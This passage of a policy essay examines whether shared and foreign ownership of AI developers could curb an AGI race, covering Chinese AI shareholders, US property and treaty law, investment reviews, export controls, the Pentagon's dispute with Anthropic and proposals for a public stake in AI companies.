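Foreign investors own or can buy shares in several of China's AI companies. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of China's leading AI developers, has said that global investors own roughly 60% of it. They include the American firms Susquehanna, General Atlantic and Carlyle. Prosus, a Dutch company, owns a little under a quarter of Tencent, where most shares carry one vote each. Anyone with access to the Hong Kong stock exchange can buy shares in Tencent or Alibaba, and the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax have also traded there since January 2026.

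DeepSeek, the best-known exception, grew on money from its founder's hedge fund. American rules also bar US investors from investing in some private Chinese AI companies. Abu Dhabi has invested in both Chinese and American AI companies. Its oldest state fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, bought shares in MiniMax's offering while another Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, was investing in MiniMax's American competitors.

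Chinese shares often carry weak rights. Foreigners who buy Alibaba's stock own part of a Cayman Islands company that relies on contracts to collect profits from some of the Chinese businesses. Chinese courts have never fully settled whether those contracts are enforceable. State bodies also own 1% stakes, known as golden shares, in some ByteDance and Alibaba subsidiaries. These stakes can carry a board seat and a say in important decisions.

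ByteDance is perhaps the closest real test of Bostrom's idea, with the countries reversed. American investors have owned a large part of this leading Chinese developer for years and would profit greatly if it succeeds. Some of them lobbied against forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok, so owning shares did give influential Americans a reason to defend a Chinese company. But the United States kept restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and American developers didn't slow down.

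## Do governments leave private and foreign ownership alone?

Foreign shareholders can keep their stake in an American AI developer only as long as the US government lets them. Bostrom thinks American property law would protect them better than a treaty would. The law does make outright seizure difficult, but a government can ruin an investment without taking any shares. In 2026 the US government used, or threatened to use, several powers that could do this to investments in Anthropic.

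### Treaties and property law

Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute that conflicts with it. Bostrom points out that the other country then has no remedy in American courts. Some treaties don't take effect in those courts until Congress passes a further law, which it may never do.

In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would go on working together on atomic research after the war unless both decided to stop. The McMahon Act of 1946 ended Britain's access to American research anyway, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. The Senate never ratified the agreement, so the case mostly shows the weakness of informal promises. But formal treaties have failed too. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, then took the land less than ten years later, after prospectors found gold.

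Property has stronger protection, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and Congress can't repeal it with an ordinary statute. Foreigners can rely on it too. In 1917 the US government requisitioned two ships that American yards were building for a Russian company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1931 that the company could claim compensation, even though the United States didn't recognise the Soviet government at the time.

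Courts sometimes stop a seizure. President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. But Congress hadn't authorised the seizure, and the owners might have lost if it had.

Bostrom treats the gold clause cases of 1935 as a rare exception to this protection. Many bonds and contracts had promised payment in gold or its equivalent. Congress cancelled those promises in 1933, and the price of an ounce of gold then rose from $20.67 to $35, so creditors received dollars worth about 41% less gold. Bostrom says that in *Perry v. United States* the Supreme Court upheld the change because Congress controls the currency.

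That reasoning comes from a companion case about private contracts. John Perry held a government bond, and the Court decided that Congress had no power to break the government's own promise to him. It still awarded him nothing, because it thought he hadn't shown that he had lost any money. The real decision is worse for Bostrom's argument than his summary of it, because Perry got no compensation even though he was right about the law.

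A rival government would have weaker protection than a private foreigner. The amendment refers to "private property", and in 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a foreign state isn't a "person" with a constitutional right to due process. Presidents can also freeze foreign assets in an emergency, as Bostrom acknowledges. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Two years later Congress authorised the president to confiscate the part under American control. A Chinese official deciding whether to buy shares in an American AI company would probably think of the frozen reserves before the Russian ships.

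### What compensation would be worth to a rival

Even a government that always paid the market price could take most of an investment's value. Suppose China owned 20% of an AI company worth $1.5 trillion. Investors see a 20% chance that the company will build AGI, making China's stake worth $1.4 trillion, and an 80% chance that it will fail, leaving the stake worth $25 billion. The stake therefore sells for its expected value of $300 billion.

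Now suppose American officials learn that the AGI works a week before the market does. They seize China's stake and pay $300 billion for it. If the project fails, they let China keep its shares, which are then worth $25 billion. China therefore gets $80 billion on average, so it loses almost three-quarters of its investment even though the government paid in full and on time. A court might award more if it found out what the officials had known, but a rival could hardly count on that.

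Payment may also come very late. The Sioux won their case over the Black Hills in 1980. The award was $17.1 million for the land at its 1877 value, plus simple interest at 5% a year, or about $105 million in total. Compound interest at the same rate would have made it around $2.6 billion. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back, and the unclaimed fund has grown to about $2 billion.

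A rival state might feel the same way about AGI. If it bought shares partly to ensure that the technology wouldn't threaten it, compensation in dollars would be a poor substitute, and the United States could freeze those dollars too. Compensation should reassure a pension fund, which only wanted money. So Bostrom is probably right that property law works better than treaties for private investors, but they aren't the investors whose governments might race to build AGI.

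Rival states tend to rely on retaliation instead. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a chip maker in the Netherlands owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares under a trustee's control. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which threatened car production in Europe, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. The court's measures stayed in place. Wingtech owned Nexperia throughout but lost its say in running it, even though the Netherlands has excellent property law.

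### Powers that fall short of seizure

A government that lowers the value of an investment usually doesn't have to pay for the loss. In 1978 the Supreme Court let New York forbid an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, although this cost the owner millions of dollars a year in rent. Courts still weigh the owner's loss against the purpose of the rule, and owners rarely win.

Foreign investors in American AI first have to consider the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for risks to national security. The president can act on its advice to block a deal or undo one that closed years ago. The Chinese company Kunlun bought a majority of the dating app Grindr in 2016, and CFIUS made it sell in 2020. The committee can also allow a purchase but limit the buyer's votes or access to information.

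Small passive stakes generally escape review. A stake that comes with a board seat or access to an AI company's technical secrets may be reviewed, and Bostrom wants foreign owners to have close to that kind of influence. In February 2025 President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese investment in AI. Letting a Chinese state fund hold a fifth of the votes in AGI Corp would require nearly the opposite policy.

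Governments also impose conditions on investors from allied countries. Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $14 billion in June 2025, after President Biden blocked the deal and President Trump reopened it. Nippon Steel gets the profits, but the US government received a golden share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

Foreign owners forced to sell can at least demand an explanation. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. Two years later, an appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence behind the order and let the company respond. The ruling was a victory for property rights, but it only gave Ralls a fairer hearing and did not return its money.

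Other rules restrict American investment in China. Since January 2025 the Treasury has banned private American investment in Chinese companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, about half the estimated amount for GPT-4. Americans may still buy listed shares. In December 2025 Congress put similar limits into law and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to write the new rules. Shared ownership does most to reduce racing when each side owns part of the other, and these rules make it harder for Americans to own part of Chinese AI companies.

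Export controls affect what a company can sell rather than who owns it, but they quickly affect shareholders too. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia expected the change to cost it $5.5 billion, and its shares fell about 7% the next day. By January 2026 the department was willing to consider licences for the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Investors have to guess which policy will be in force when the chips are ready. Bostrom would leave chip controls in place, since his model protects ownership and not sales.

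The Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law, lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. According to Bostrom, officials can also use it to make companies disclose their capabilities and, in extreme cases, to control prices. The government pays for what it orders, so shareholders might lose little money, but managers would lose some of their freedom to refuse a customer. That matters a great deal if they think the customer will use the product dangerously.

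### Export controls on Claude

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within four days of their release (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, and the order forced a shutdown of the systems.

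The controls lasted less than three weeks. The department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Investors lost little. At May's rate, Anthropic's entire revenue for eighteen days would have been about $2.3 billion, and the actual cost was presumably much smaller because the models were new. But the case shows that a host government can stop a release within days on safety grounds, which Anthropic's public shareholders have no power to do.

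Foreign owners were in a less comfortable position. Singapore's GIC had invested in Anthropic again in May, and a few weeks later a ban on foreign access would have cut off users in Singapore, even though GIC still had all its shares. A government that bought a stake in the hope of sharing in the technology would have learned that owning shares doesn't guarantee access to it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

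The most serious conflict between the US government and an AI developer began with a July 2025 contract, in which the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two bans.

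The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law on surveillance hadn't anticipated what AI could do. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

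Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement could have destroyed Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and they would have had to choose between those contracts and renting Anthropic the computers it needs to run Claude. Anthropic's own military contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the government had far more power over Anthropic through its business partners than as a customer.

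The formal designation in March was narrower than the announcement and covered supplies for military systems. It relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Section 3252, from a 2010 law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
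| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stays in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked, but wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The entire official justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after the announcements. The government also backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude once the military had installed it.

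The appeals court reached a different result under the other statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, so it could deny the military some of Claude's functions. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also thought the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to catch saboteurs, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying and losing its business.

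On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

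Despite its insults, the government has a reasonable argument. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting it, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. That seems a good reason for the government to buy from another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

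The dispute also reveals a problem with Bostrom's idea that the company and the government would each hold a veto. The company wanted to rule out two risky uses, and the government tried to override the veto by threatening the rest of the company's business. A private veto isn't an independent check if the government can make using it this expensive, at least when the government is the customer.

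### What Anthropic's investors did

Bostrom expects powerful shareholders to defend an AI company against its government, but the evidence for this from this case is limited and mixed. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to the California court, and the company heard similar concerns from investors. Anthropic said the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

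The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a group of investors who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Mission Driven Finance and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. These are mostly small funds and charities with a social mission. None of Anthropic's largest shareholders joined them, but four technology trade associations whose members include Amazon and Google also supported the company. The largest owners may have preferred to work through associations, or to talk to officials in private, because they had government contracts of their own to protect.

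The dispute didn't drive investors away. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between the spring and June, and it held a record public offering in November despite the September ruling. Its revenue was growing so fast that nobody can tell how much the dispute cost it. Judge Lin had suspended the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. This supports Bostrom's faith in American courts, since the suspension came before most of the damage. But her reasons had nothing to do with property. Anthropic relied on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the statutes, and a foreign shareholder could have added very little to that case.

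### Three proposals for a public stake

While the Pentagon was trying to exclude Anthropic, President Trump was considering whether the government should own part of it. On 5 June, he described a plan in which companies would give "pieces" of themselves to the public (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He told reporters it "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He gave no figure for the size of the stakes.

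Deutscher wrote that OpenAI had been discussing something similar with the White House for over a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that paid dividends to American households. In early July, Sam Altman reportedly suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50%, a stake he values at $7 trillion. Altman asked to meet him in June and said he supported public ownership but couldn't accept half, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Altman has a financial reason to prefer his own version, because a company that gives away 5% comes out ahead if this lowers its chance of losing 50% by more than about ten percentage points.

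The table shows what the plans would be worth to each of about 340 million Americans if the fund paid out 4% of its value a year. The 5% plan here covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, at their November valuations. The last column adds the 21% federal tax on corporate profits.

| Arrangement | Value of the fund | Yearly payment per person | Government's claim on $100 of pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|---|
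| Corporate tax only | None | None | $21 |
| 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI | $138 billion | $16 | $25 |
| Sanders's plan | $7 trillion | $820 | $60.50 |

The 5% plan is therefore mostly symbolic unless these companies become many times more valuable. That could happen if AI replaced most human work, and people who had lost their wages would then own a small share of the companies whose AI replaced them. Norway's oil fund is worth over $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, but it took decades of oil money to reach that size.

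Sanders's plan would also face a serious legal challenge. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) cites the law professor Ilya Somin's view that a tax payable in stock amounts to confiscation. There is a close precedent in an old farm programme that made raisin growers hand over 47% of their crop to the government in one year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this was a taking that required compensation. If the same rule applied to shares, the government would have to pay the full $7 trillion value of the shares in its fund. Congress could avoid much of the problem by taxing the companies in cash and using the money to buy shares, but few of the companies have that much cash.

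The president can get shares without a statute if companies agree to hand them over. The administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to Huddleston and DeHaven, who doubt that such deals are truly voluntary. In August 2025, Intel gave the government a stake of about 10% in return for federal grants, most of which the government had already promised. Two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly called on Intel's chief executive to resign. An AI developer that needs permits, contracts and export licences would be vulnerable to similar pressure.

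None of the AI proposals seems to have gone much further. On 7 October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation. The federal government wasn't among the main shareholders when Anthropic went public in November. Sanders's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### A regulator that owns shares

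The main argument for a public stake is that it would spread the gains. Michael Bloomberg objects in *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea* that Americans already benefit, both as users of AI and through their pension funds. But share ownership is so concentrated that most people's pensions give them only a small part of the profits.

A government stake might also make the public more willing to tolerate AI companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Bostrom thinks a company may be safer from expropriation if states or pension funds own some of it, because people who feel left out could come to resent a company with only private owners. By that reasoning, private owners could make their remaining shares safer by giving up 5% of the company.

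Critics worry that owning shares in AI companies would bias the government's judgement. Huddleston and DeHaven say a regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that lowered the value of its own shares, and that officials might favour those companies when awarding contracts. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason to keep them from failing. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want this, and that a fund may mainly protect them from regulation and competition.

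The size of the conflict depends heavily on the plan. Suppose a strict safety rule would lower the value of AI companies by 10%. The 5% fund would lose about $14 billion, which is small for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and every household's dividend would shrink, so officials would find it much harder to pass the rule.

But the government already has a conflict of this kind, because it taxes profits. If companies pay the full 21% rate, a 5% stake raises its claim on each $100 of profit only from $21 to about $25. Anyone who trusts officials to regulate companies they tax has little reason to worry about the extra $4. Voting shares and board seats are more troubling because they would let a president pressure a company in private, whereas the Pentagon had to defend its treatment of Anthropic in court.

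Sanders reasonably wants the votes to block harmful decisions, which ordinary shareholders can't do at the leading developers. The votes might not be enough at Anthropic. If the company issued enough ordinary voting stock to give the government half of all its shares, the government would cast only about 29% of the general vote, because the founders' special share would still carry 50.1%. A law overriding that share would solve this, but it would take away the founders' control as well as half of every shareholder's stake.

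A fund without votes would avoid some of these problems, especially if its managers were independent of the agencies that regulate AI. Norway goes further by investing its fund entirely abroad, so the Norwegian government doesn't regulate most of what it owns. The United States can't easily do the same, since the leading AI developers outside China are nearly all American. Other countries could use such a fund to share the profits of American AI with their citizens without giving their own regulators a reason to go easy on it, though they would still depend on Washington to let them keep the shares.
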